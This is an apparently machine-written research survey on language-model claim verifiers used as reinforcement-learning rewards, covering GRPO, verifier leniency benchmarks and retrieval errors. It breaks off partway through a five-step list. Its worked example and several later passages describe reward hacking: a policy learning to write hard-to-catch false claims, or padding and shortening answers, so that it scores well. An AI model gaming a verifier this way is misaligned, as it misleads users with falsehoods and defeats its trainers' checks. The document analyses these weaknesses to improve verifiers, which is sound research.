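# Weaknesses of language-model claim verifiers used as reinforcement-learning rewards

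## How a claim checker becomes a training reward

A claim checker is an automatic system that estimates how much of a text is true. It breaks a language model's long answer into separate factual statements, looks up evidence for each one, and uses a second language model to judge whether the evidence supports the statement. Researchers built these systems to evaluate models and later began using them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model (called the policy) produces answers, a scoring system gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training procedure changes the policy so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. When the reward comes from a claim checker, the policy learns to write statements the checker accepts, which are mostly but not always true.

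Answers to mathematics and programming exercises can be checked without a claim checker, because a program can compare the final result with the known one or run the code. Several paragraphs on a medieval trade route can't be checked this way. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta's research group FAIR, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with the non-reasoning models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B. On six sets of questions that call for long factual answers, the reasoning models hallucinated more, by 10 and 13 percentage points on average. The researchers hypothesize that this is because reinforcement learning has concentrated on logic and code, where answers are easier to check, and neglected facts.

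### From an answer to a number

The main line of claim checkers began with FActScore (2023), which checked biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) reused FActScore's instructions for splitting a text into claims but replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. VeriScore, from later in 2024, kept Google Search and narrowed which statements to check. All three extract claims, retrieve evidence, judge each claim and combine the judgments into one score.

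Extraction turns the answer into a list of claims, each a single checkable factual statement. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses very small pieces because a single sentence often mixes truth and error. In ChatGPT's biographies, the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions and figures of speech. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) instructs the model to list only statements that evidence could settle, and human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. Poor extraction can undermine every later step. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) requires entailment, meaning that the claim must be true if the answer is true, and also tests whether missing context would change the verdict.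 In its example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in some other field and mark the claim false.

In the second step, a search component called the retriever picks what the checker will read from a set of documents called its source collection. FActScore's retriever pulls passages from Wikipedia. VeriScore's sends the claim to Google as a query and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet. The checker reads the snippets but does not open the linked pages. When Song and colleagues had people label the results, the top result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time and the tenth result 13.3% of the time.

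Then the verifier decides whether the claim is acceptable. In all three checkers the verifier is a language model working from a prompt. FActScore's prompt consists of the retrieved passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". The verifier's label for a claim is its verdict, and there are three possible verdicts:

- *Supported*: the evidence backs every part of the claim.
- *Contradicted*: the evidence conflicts with at least one part.
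- *Not addressed*: the evidence leaves some part of the claim open. VeriScore calls this "inconclusive" and also puts here the few claims on which search results disagree with each other.

Song and colleagues gave annotators 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from model answers, along with the search results for each. The annotators marked 176 claims (55%) as supported and 9 (2.8%) as contradicted. The other 135 (about 42%) were inconclusive, 7 of them because the search results conflicted. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. The language models also did worse when the prompt offered three options.

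The merger makes the verifier's job easier, but the "unsupported" label then covers both false claims and true claims that are hard to find in ten snippets. In one of the paper's examples, VeriScore rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. Song and colleagues concede that with their system it is hard to tell whether such a claim is a hallucination. Someone who builds a reward has to decide how much to penalise a claim when no source is found, and some designs penalise only contradictions.

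The last step combines the verdicts into a score. The simplest is factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims extracted from the answer. FActScore is the average precision over many answers, excluding those in which the model declined to respond. A model can raise its precision by writing less, as Min and colleagues themselves pointed out. For example, an answer whose only claim is supported has a precision of 1.

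SAFE therefore added a second quantity, recall, and VeriScore adopted it. Recall here means the number of supported claims divided by a target K, with a ceiling of 1. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all tested models to that type of question, which came to 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of everyday chatbot conversations. The score for one answer is then

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

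For a biography with K = 26, the one-claim answer has a recall of 1/26 and scores about 0.07. An answer with 26 claims, 20 of them supported, has precision and recall of 0.77 and scores 0.77. Song and colleagues note that the formula favours long answers, even for questions that a short one would answer. Researchers still use it widely. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on making long answers more factual, uses VeriScore as its primary metric, now with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

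### Reading documents or relying on memory

A verifier can also work without documents. If the prompt contains only the claim and the question "True or False?", the language model has to answer from what it learned in training. This saves the search step. Min and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost. They collected biographies from three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI), paid people to check every claim against Wikipedia, and then had several automatic verifiers estimate the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported.

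| Who judged the claims | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators with Wikipedia | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Small LLaMA model with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Small LLaMA model with passages and a second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

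When ChatGPT checked claims without retrieved passages, it accepted 90.1% of those in its own biographies, while the true figure was 58.3%. This error ranked it above PerplexityAI, which human annotators had ranked first. Providing retrieved passages corrected the ranking and most of the error, but ChatGPT still overrated InstructGPT by 5 points and itself by nearly 7.

The second test in the bottom row uses a separate model to estimate how probable each word of the claim is, and the combined verifier accepts a claim only if both tests do. Its score came within 1.4 points of the human figure for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but fell about 10 points below it for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues conclude that the best verifier depends on which model wrote the text. This is a more serious problem in training than in a one-off comparison, because the policy's writing changes with every update,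 and a verifier that suited its first answers may not suit its later ones.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can credit a claim that is false or that its evidence does not support (a false acceptance), or deny credit to a true claim (a false rejection). These errors push the average score in opposite directions, so the average can look good even when both are common.

Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the small LLaMA model did, but most of its mistakes were false acceptances, so its averages came out too high. The LLaMA model with the second test made more mistakes, but they were spread across both directions, and its averages were often closer to the human ones. Such averages are good enough for ranking a dozen chatbots. Scores from the two best versions of the automatic FActScore had a correlation of 0.99 across twelve models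 and a set of human-written biographies.

Training uses scores for single answers, and two checkers can agree closely on average scores but less closely on single answers. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to reproduce VeriScore's output in one pass. The copy's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.94 when averaged over each tested model, but at 0.80 answer by answer. The copy gave the opposite label to about 18% of VeriScore's claims and missed another 15% altogether. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, which makes mistakes of its own, so they don't directly measure agreement with the truth.

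### How GRPO uses the score

Speed was the first obstacle to using these checkers as live rewards, because training needs a score for every answer the policy writes. Rajendhran and colleagues reported that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to score a typical 14-sentence answer, with 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 Google searches and 23 calls to the verifier. Earlier projects avoided this delay during training by scoring answers in advance, pairing better ones with worse ones, and training on the fixed pairs. Chen and colleagues instead rebuilt VeriScore to run its steps in parallel, with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model as extractor and verifier, and cut the time per answer from about 2 minutes to under 5 seconds.

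Chen and colleagues used a different version of VeriScore to supply the training reward and kept the original for the final evaluation. On the original VeriScore, the trained model's hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts. They count the use of separate verifiers as partial evidence that the policy did not simply adapt to one of them. The evidence does seem only partial, because both versions split answers in the same way and search the same web, so a misleading snippet could well lead both to accept the same false claim.

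The training method was GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO values each answer only relative to its peers for the same prompt. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes several different answers to one question.
2. The checker scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. What remains is the answer's advantage, positive for above-average answers and negative for the rest.
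4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an above-average answer becomes more likely, and every token in a below-average answer less likely. A limit on the size of each adjustment and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes gradual.

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. In their survey of these methods, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that this step removes the scale of the reward. A group whose scores barely differ therefore produces as strong an update as a group whose scores differ widely, even if the small difference came from a verifier's mistake. Chen and colleagues used a variant that skips the division.

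GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same value, as Shen and colleagues describe, so it does not separate the claims that raised the score from the rest. If an answer scores above its group's average, the algorithm reinforces all of it, including the false claims that the verifier accepted and even those it caught.

An invented example shows how a small verifier error can grow under this procedure. Suppose an answer contains 10 claims, of which 6 are true, and the verifier accepts 95% of true claims and 15% of false ones. On average it accepts 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 true claims and 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 false ones, for an average score of 6.3 out of 10. This is very accurate as a measurement, since the correct score is 6 and the 0.3 lost to false rejections offsets half of the 0.6 gained from false acceptances.

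Some false claims may be harder to catch, perhaps because they concern obscure people or closely resemble something a search engine will return. If the verifier accepts 60% of these, and the policy replaces its 4 ordinary false claims with 4 of them, the score becomes 5.7 + 4 × 0.60 = 8.1. The answer still has 6 true claims out of 10.

That answer could be one of four in a GRPO group, again with invented numbers. Two ordinary answers have 6 true claims each and score 6.3. The third is a real improvement, with 8 true claims and 2 ordinary false ones, and scores 8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.15 = 7.9. The fourth has 6 true claims and 4 hard-to-catch false ones, and scores 8.1. The group average is 7.15, so the improved answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and the deceptive one +0.95. GRPO therefore reinforces the deceptive answer most, even though it has no more true claims than the ordinary ones. An answer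 whose false claims are all ordinary would need 9 true claims to score higher.

The gap between the 15% and 60% acceptance rates causes more trouble than leniency itself. If the verifier accepted 15% of all false claims, replacing a false claim with a true one would always add 0.8 to the score, and replacing it with another false claim would add nothing. Even a verifier that accepted 60% of all false claims would rank the answers in the right order on average, though each correction would add only 0.35. GRPO cancels errors that affect every answer in the group equally, but it amplifies errors that depend on what the policy writes.

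In a one-off evaluation, the model has not been trained against the verifier, so hard-to-catch falsehoods appear only as often as the model happens to produce them. During training, each time such an answer wins in its group, similar answers become more common in later groups, where they can win again. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The example assumes that hard-to-catch falsehoods exist and that the policy produces them often enough for the effect to build up. Whether both assumptions hold for real verifiers and policies is an empirical question.

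A policy can also raise its score without improving the answer, even when every verdict is correct. It can write fewer and safer claims, or pad its answer with filler claims, which are true and supported but do not help answer the question. Chen and colleagues found that training on factuality alone produced much shorter and less detailed answers. Their reward therefore combines precision with a term for the number of supported facts and a term for whether a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer.

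### What laboratories disclose

Meta's paper shows that a large laboratory has a working recipe of this kind and has published the code. It is much harder to establish from companies' system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, whether they use such rewards for the models they sell. In the short section on data and training in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI explains that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The section names no claim checker or other source of reward. The card's overview credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't explain there who or what does the grading.

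These documents report factual accuracy more often as a test result than as a training reward. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports higher overall accuracy than Opus 4.8 and slightly more made-up factual claims. According to the website Aigazine, a second-hand source, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to check GPT-5.2 and found incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1. Such a grader is close to a claim checker, but OpenAI was using it to evaluate a finished model. The Astra card's training section doesn't mention any rewards, so its omission of claim checkers is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't train with them.

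## Judges that credit too much: court decisions and repeated reports of one trial

The invented example of a policy that swaps ordinary falsehoods for hard-to-catch ones required a verifier that accepts some bad claims much more often than others. Two studies from 2026 tested real models for this weakness, one with court decisions and one with clinical trials. In both, the researchers gave the verifier its evidence directly, so poor search cannot explain its mistakes, although retrieval errors cause many failures in complete systems. Neither study trained a policy, so they can show which claims a verifier would reward too generously, but not whether a model would learn to write them.

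Verifiers often accept claims that the evidence does not entail, an error called lenient entailment. The evidence may only discuss the same subject, or it may support only part of the claim.

### Claims about court decisions

Lawyers often follow a citation with a short explanation in parentheses, for example that the court upheld bail for a man who had threatened to shoot police officers. A reader can check such a claim against the text of the decision. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used this form to build PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 claims about decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025.

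They began with 85 briefs that lawyers had filed with the court. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, extracted more than 700 parentheticals, and the researchers kept 180 that were not quotations and took some legal reasoning to check. These served as examples of style. A language model then read 85 decisions and wrote up to ten supported claims about each, 849 in total. With the full decision in front of it, the model then produced distorted versions of two kinds:

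- Refuted claims contradict the decision. The model swapped in another name from the same decision, reversed the outcome, changed a condition (such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of"), or credited the majority's ruling to a dissent.
- Not-found claims add something that the decision never mentions. This could be a relevant precedent that the court did not cite, a common argument that the court had supposedly declined to address, or a plausible detail such as the length of a sentence.

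The final set has two refuted claims and one not-found claim for every supported one.

Seven models then judged the claims, each receiving the full decision, one claim and a minimal prompt asking for one of the three labels. Demir and Canbaz's safety measure is the false entailment rate, the share of refuted and not-found claims that a model calls supported. Across the seven models, 4.3% of refuted claims and 15.4% of not-found claims were called supported. The models accepted 97.8% of the supported claims, so false rejections were rarer.

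| Model | Supported claims accepted | Refuted claims accepted | Not-found claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 100% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 99% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 99% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Without Llama, the average acceptance rate for not-found claims falls from 15.4% to 9.9%, while the average for refuted claims stays at 4.3%. All seven models accepted not-found claims more often than refuted ones, but the difference is negligible for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

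Chen and colleagues also used Llama 3.3 70B as the verifier in Meta's training recipe. If each accepted claim earns one point, then at Llama's acceptance rates a refuted claim earns 0.04 points on average, a not-found claim 0.49 and a supported claim 0.89. A policy would gain 0.44 points by replacing a contradicted statement with one the source doesn't address, and another 0.40 by replacing that with a supported one. The first change is probably easier, since it takes no knowledge of the case. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview as verifier, the first change would earn almost nothing and the second about 0.96. These figures apply only loosely to Meta's setup, because its verifier read search snippets and judged ordinary answers.

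Llama's false entailment rate also depends on the mix of unsupported claims. It is 19.2% over all the unsupported claims in PARCEL, but two thirds of those are refuted claims, which Llama usually catches. Contradictions were rare in the ordinary model answers that Song and colleagues had people label, and with the mix in their sample, Llama's rates would average 46%. That is probably too high for everyday text, since PARCEL's absent claims were written to look plausible.

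Invented precedents were the hardest of the absent claims. The models labelled 72% of them correctly on average, and Llama only 24%. Among the refuted claims, the models did worst when the majority's ruling was credited to a dissent (86% correct) and best when a condition was altered (97%). An altered condition conflicts with a particular sentence, but to find a misattributed ruling, a model must keep track of who is speaking in a long document.

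Demir and Canbaz suggest letting several models vote, because all seven they tested misjudged only 8 of the 3,396 claims. But at least four of the seven misjudged 158 claims (4.65%), so a majority vote could fail on up to that many, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview alone failed on about 3%. Voting may still be worthwhile where only weaker models are affordable.

Some of the counted errors are debatable. One decision upheld a conviction under Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a) without describing the offence. A claim labelled not-found described the case as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", which is what that provision covers, and models frequently accepted it. Demir and Canbaz count this as a false acceptance because the wording is not in the decision, and they conclude that the models' legal knowledge overrode the text. Accepting the claim does no harm if the reward is meant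 to track truth. Judging from memory is still worrying, because it led ChatGPT to accept too many claims in Min and colleagues' test.

The benchmark has two other weaknesses. The paper describes no general human check of the machine-written labels, so some claims labeled "absent" may follow from the decision. The best performer, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, also extracted the parentheticals that set the style, and it may have written the claims too, since the paper names no other model as their writer. Gemini's low error rate may therefore partly reflect agreement with itself.

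### Two papers from one trial

The medical study concerns a subtler mistake, in which every document is relevant and supports the claim. A clinical trial often leads to several publications. After the main report, later papers may cover particular groups of patients, side effects or longer-term results. They all describe the same patients, so any chance quirk in the sample or flaw in how the trial was run will affect every paper. Suppose an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in one trial. The chance that it looks effective in two independent trials is 0.25%, but if the second paper only reanalyses the first trial, the chance that it looks effective in both papers stays close to 5%.

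Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether verifiers account for this difference. They assembled 14 sets of clinical evidence, each with a fixed claim, some initial evidence and several possible additions. They used publication records and trial registration numbers to establish which papers reported on the same trial. In one set, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines, and the initial evidence includes the main report of the STRIVE trial. The possible additions include a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of ARISE, a separate trial of the same drug.

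Each model did two tasks in separate calls. In the recognition task, it received both additions and had to choose the one that brought independent evidence. In the verification task, it received the claim, the initial evidence and one addition. It had to quote and label each passage, give an overall verdict such as "supported" or "mixed evidence", score the strength of support from 0 to 100, and set several flags. The main measure was a yes-or-no flag for independent corroboration, which should be "no" when the added paper comes from a trial already in the evidence.

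Three of the sets in the original test isolated the question of whether two papers came from the same trial. In all three, GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in 10 of 10 recognition calls. In the verification task, it then flagged the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in 5 of 5 calls for each set, or 15 of 15 in total. The study doesn't report how far the support score rose. Krishna and colleagues relied on the flag rather than the score because a second paper can legitimately add detail, and so change the score, without being a second study. The measured error is therefore a miscount of the independent studies behind the claim, and the verdict "supported" may still be right.

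GPT-5.5 did well on the other tests. When the researchers repeated a passage word for word or added nothing, it recognised this in all 45 calls. It ignored favourable results from the wrong group of patients in all 15 calls that tested this, and registered opposing results as conflict in another 15 out of 15. A new title and a new set of results seem to have been enough for it to mistake the same trial for a new one.

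GPT-5.5 recognised the shared origin but still gave the wrong flag, which differences between the prompts may partly explain. The recognition prompt includes the rule that a follow-up or secondary analysis of the same study is not independent. The ordinary verification prompt doesn't contain that rule, and the model's recognition answer was never passed to it. GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean another supporting paper. In two later sets, the researchers added trial identifiers and an instruction to group papers by trial before judging. GPT-5.5's wrong flags fell from 4 of 5 calls to none in both sets, and it still credited the truly independent trial every time.

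The instruction did not help two small models. Qwen3-4B had also chosen the independent trial in every recognition call, but in both later sets it wrongly flagged the same-trial paper in 5 of 5 calls both with and without the instruction. Gemma 3 4B did the same. No experiment in the study gave a model its own recognition answer before asking for the verdict, so it is unknown whether that would help.

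The evidence is narrow because the 15 calls are five repetitions on each of three sets. They show that the answer is stable rather than that the error is common across medicine. The comparison with other models has gaps because those models often broke the required format. Changing the order of the instructions in the two later sets made little difference, and GPT-5.5 still raised the wrong flag in 16 of 20 calls across the two versions of the prompt.

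If the reward scores each claim separately, counting several reports of one trial as separate trials may do no harm, because one good paper is enough to support a claim. It would matter if the reward gave more credit to well-corroborated claims, or if the policy wrote that "several trials" had confirmed a result. A policy could then get credit by citing three papers from one trial, which is easier than finding three trials.

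### What verifiers accept as support

In both tests the verifier accepted evidence that was close to the claim but did not establish it. Other tests focus on particular kinds of such evidence, and their error rates are often much higher than PARCEL's averages.

Topical overlap is one reason judges credit too much. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested fourteen model configurations on real legal citations that had been deliberately corrupted. When the cited case was replaced with an unrelated one, the models caught 93–100% of the errors. When only the page number was changed, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in lawyers' briefs. The models were given the text of the wrong page each time. In one example, a sentence about judging statements in their context cited a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrongly wrote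 that the page "explicitly says" something to that effect.

When GPT-5 missed a page error, its explanation quoted or described text that was not on the page about two thirds of the time. Such explanations would reassure anyone who checks a verifier by reading them. Verma's figures may slightly overstate the problem, because legal analysts agreed with his constructed labels only 84–88% of the time, and a neighbouring page sometimes supports the same point.

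Judges can also score partial support as full support. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a claim that a passage justifies with a slightly stronger version that it does not. For example, a passage that gives Ebola's reproduction number as around 1.5 to 2.0 does not justify the claim that it is 2.0. In other pairs, the stronger version changes "may" to "will", an association to a cause, or a finding about children to one about patients in general. A sound verifier should give the stronger version a lower score.

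Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 198 such pairs. The usual prompt, which asked whether the passage supported the claim, had a failure rate of 47.2%. A failure meant that the stronger version scored at least as high as the weaker one, or that the program could not read the reply. Many failures were probably ties in which both versions counted as fully supported, since the judges had only three levels to choose from (full, partial and no support). In training, a policy loses no reward by dropping "may" when the two versions tie. When the prompt asked whether the passage justified a claim of that strength, the failure rate fell to 24.5%. It was 50.9% with a control prompt that contained irrelevant criteria, so the improvement came from the question about strength rather than from longer instructions.

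It is harder to detect that a claim is missing from a source than that the source contradicts it. A verifier can reject a contradicted claim once it finds the conflicting passage, but it has to check the whole document to conclude that a claim is absent. The more the document resembles the claim, the harder this becomes. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained small verifiers on scientific claims with different kinds of missing evidence. A verifier trained on cases where a placeholder replaced the evidence learned to recognise those perfectly, but failed on all 54 test cases where the evidence was on topic but incomplete. Training on unrelated passages raised the success rate only to 21.6%, and that verifier called 57.4% of the incomplete cases supported. Training on near misses raised the success rate to 69.1%. A verifier that scores well on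 missing evidence may therefore have learned only to detect blank or off-topic text.

In the same study, people reviewed 250 passages that the researchers had automatically picked as related but insufficient, and found that 10.8% of the cases were mislabelled, ambiguous or otherwise unusable. PARCEL's labels are unchecked, and a similar share of bad cases among its absent claims would explain a good part of the stronger models' errors, though not Llama's 48.8%.

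Verifiers also supply missing steps themselves. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, gives an example in which a model reached a correct conclusion but left out the rule that connected its premises to it. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The traffic-law claim in PARCEL passed in much the same way, because the verifier filled the gap with its own knowledge of the statute. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language-model judges under-use verdicts that take neither side, even where their instructions allow them, which can also lead them to credit too much.

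### Asking the judge for a quotation

An obvious remedy is to make the verifier quote the passage that supports the claim before it gives a verdict. *FaaF* (Katranidis and Barany, 2024) was an early test of this. It extracted 281 facts from good answers to 50 questions, then asked models whether two weaker answers to each question contained those facts. A model working without the source wrote the first kind of answer, which was full of related but often wrong or incomplete material. The second kind deliberately gave little information. Human judges found 30.6% of the facts in the first kind of answer and 8.5% in the second.

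The verifiers did badly with a plain "True or False?" prompt. Claude 3 Opus appeared to misjudge 76.3% of the facts against the thin answers, but most of these errors came from the measuring program, which searched each reply for the words "True" and "False" and often found both. When Katranidis and Barany had the model fill in a form that allowed only fixed answers, the figure fell to 6.7%. A verifier can therefore appear lenient because of the code that parses its replies. Almost all the remaining errors were false acceptances, which were more common with the related material than with the thin answers.

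They then added a field for an exact quotation, which the model had to fill in before giving its verdict. The table gives the percentage of facts on which the model disagreed with the human annotators.

| Text under judgment | GPT-4 Turbo, no quotation | GPT-4 Turbo, with quotation | Claude 3 Opus, no quotation | Claude 3 Opus, with quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, contains every fact | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
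| Related but unreliable answer | 22.4 | 15.6 | 15.3 | 24.1 |
| Thin answer | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Asking for a supporting quotation helped GPT-4 Turbo but hurt Claude on the texts where the main danger was lenience. Katranidis and Barany found two opposing effects. If the model finds nothing to quote, the empty field makes the missing support clear and prevents a false acceptance. If it finds a sentence that supports only part of the claim, it may accept the whole claim. In their example, the claim was that the "human climate niche" means the conditions that have supported human life over the past thousand years, but the text defined the term without mentioning any period. Claude correctly rejected the claim when it wasn't asked for a quotation. When asked for one, it copied out the definition and accepted the claim.

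Adding a third answer, "not clear from the passage", which the program counted as a rejection, was safer for the larger models. On the related but unreliable answers, it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's errors from 22.4% to 17.7% and Claude 3 Opus's from 15.3% to 14.5%. It did not consistently help the smaller models. Song and colleagues had found that models did worse when given three verdicts to choose from, so the benefit depends on the model and the task.

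A program can check that a quotation appears in the source, as Krishna and colleagues did when they discarded replies with inexact quotes. This would catch the invented passages that Verma found, but not the climate example, where the quotation was exact but incomplete. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) therefore accepts a "supported" verdict only if the judge also reports that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts. The judge still makes that report itself, so a lenient judge could wrongly report full coverage.

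Stricter instructions reduce false acceptances but usually increase false rejections. Verma rewrote his prompt to require support on the cited page, and every model caught more wrong pages. In court opinions, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of wrong pages, up from 55.5%, but its false-alarm rate on valid citations rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false-alarm rate rose from 11.9% to 36.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved its detection rate by 15 percentage points while its false-alarm rate rose by one point, although it still missed nearly half of the wrong pages.

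In some settings, verifiers already err mostly by being too strict. *Peerify* (2026), which tests whether models can check reviewers' statements about scientific papers, includes a manual inspection of 150 verifier errors. In 55.3% of them, the verifier had the right passage but did not label the claim as supported because a small detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word. Using such a verifier as a reward would train a policy to copy the source's wording and would penalize accurate paraphrase.

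Published error rates also depend on the answer key. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), both annotators judged that 38% of a sample of supposed model errors were annotation mistakes or debatable cases. Two verifiers can also disagree widely when there is no answer key. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search answers, researchers ran a language-model judge and a dedicated checking model, MiniCheck, on the same 2,000 claims. The judge found 11.0% unsupported and MiniCheck found 28.8%, and the researchers treat neither figure as the truth. A verifier that is lenient on hard cases can still be mostly right on ordinary ones. In a later comparison of factuality-training methods, human auditors found that most of the claims a verifier had accepted were correct.

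## Search that returns weak or look-alike sources

In the tests of court decisions and clinical trials, researchers chose the verifier's evidence. In a complete checker, the retriever chooses it, and may miss the page that would settle a claim or return pages that resemble the claim without settling it. When the retriever misses a page, the policy mostly loses reward for true claims. A look-alike page is more dangerous in training because a lenient verifier may accept it as support.

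### The same claims in small and full collections

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a November 2026 study from the University of Ostrava, separates errors of search from errors of judgment. The researchers checked the same 293 claims twice, first against tiny collections in which almost any search would find the evidence, and then against millions of passages. The claims came from three public datasets:

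- FEVER supplied 100 claims derived from Wikipedia, split almost equally between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The last two labels correspond to the verdicts contradicted and not addressed.
- FEVER 2.0 supplied 93 claims with the same labels, which their writers had made deliberately hard for automatic checkers.
- AVeriTeC supplied 100 real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Two thirds of them are false, and the dataset has a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

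The small collections held only passages that the datasets' annotators had marked as evidence. FEVER had 46, FEVER 2.0 had 52, and AVeriTeC had between one and ten question-and-answer pairs for each claim. The full collection for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 was a snapshot of Wikipedia, cut into 20.8 million two-sentence passages. For AVeriTeC it was 72,768 archived web documents, with a separate set for each claim.

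The researchers compared several ways of searching. Their single-pass retriever uses the claim itself as its only query. It ranks passages once by shared words and once by similarity of meaning, then merges the rankings into a list of up to 40 passages. A small model compares each passage with the claim and reorders the list, and the verifier reads at most eight passages. The search agent is a language model that decides whether to search, read, reorder its findings or stop, and it can make at most six searches and twelve decisions per claim. The verifier and the agent were both a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

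With the single-pass retriever, the checker gave the correct final label to the following numbers of claims.

| Claims | Small collection | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, evidence exists (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, "not enough information" (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, evidence exists (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, "not enough information" (31) | 25 | 8 |
| AVeriTeC, refuted (66) | 42 | 20 |
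| AVeriTeC, supported (21) | 17 | 14 |
| AVeriTeC, other labels (13) | 6 | 2 |

Accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. On the two Wikipedia datasets, accuracy barely changed on claims with evidence, even though the retriever delivered the complete evidence less often (for 54 of 66 FEVER claims, down from 65). Nearly all of the loss was on claims whose correct label was "not enough information".

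On AVeriTeC, accuracy fell mainly on claims with a definite answer. Its archived collections contain every page the annotators cited for only 39 of 99 claims, and the retriever gave the verifier all of those pages for only 6. The evidence also changed from the annotators' short answers, which sometimes gave away the conclusion, to raw page text, so the size of the collection alone can't explain the drop. Missing a refutation does little harm when the reward credits only supported claims and the verifier answers "not enough information" instead, but a reward that penalises only contradictions leaves the false claim unpunished.

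In the small collections, where search was nearly perfect, most of the remaining mistakes were judgment errors. The single-pass retriever gave the verifier complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence, but the checker got 62 of the 228 wrong, 56 of them despite having complete evidence. In 33 of those 56 cases, it answered "not enough information" to a claim with a definite label. The verifier itself had declined to decide in 15 of the 33, and in the other 18 a safeguard in the program overrode its decision. One safeguard, meant for claims about what somebody said, was triggered by the word "states" in a claim about the share of revenue that goes to states in Nigeria.

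The FEVER dataset includes the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The verifier found the sentence that refutes this and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. It made the same error on four other refuted claims. A reward based only on the verdict field would have rewarded all five false claims. In a test that gave ten models identical evidence, eight sometimes produced a verdict that contradicted their own assessment of the passages.

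The verdicts were also unstable. In a second run against the full collections, the verifier received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. A later run that kept a single copy of the model loaded was much more consistent. The researchers suspect the server's cache caused the changes but did not confirm this. In GRPO, such changes would add noise to the comparison between answers.

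### How a claim finds pages that resemble it

A likely explanation for the Wikipedia result has five steps, and the Ostrava study supports some of them better than others.

1. The checker uses the claim as its search query. This is a fact about the design of the single-pass retriever, and VeriScore sends claims to Google in the same way.
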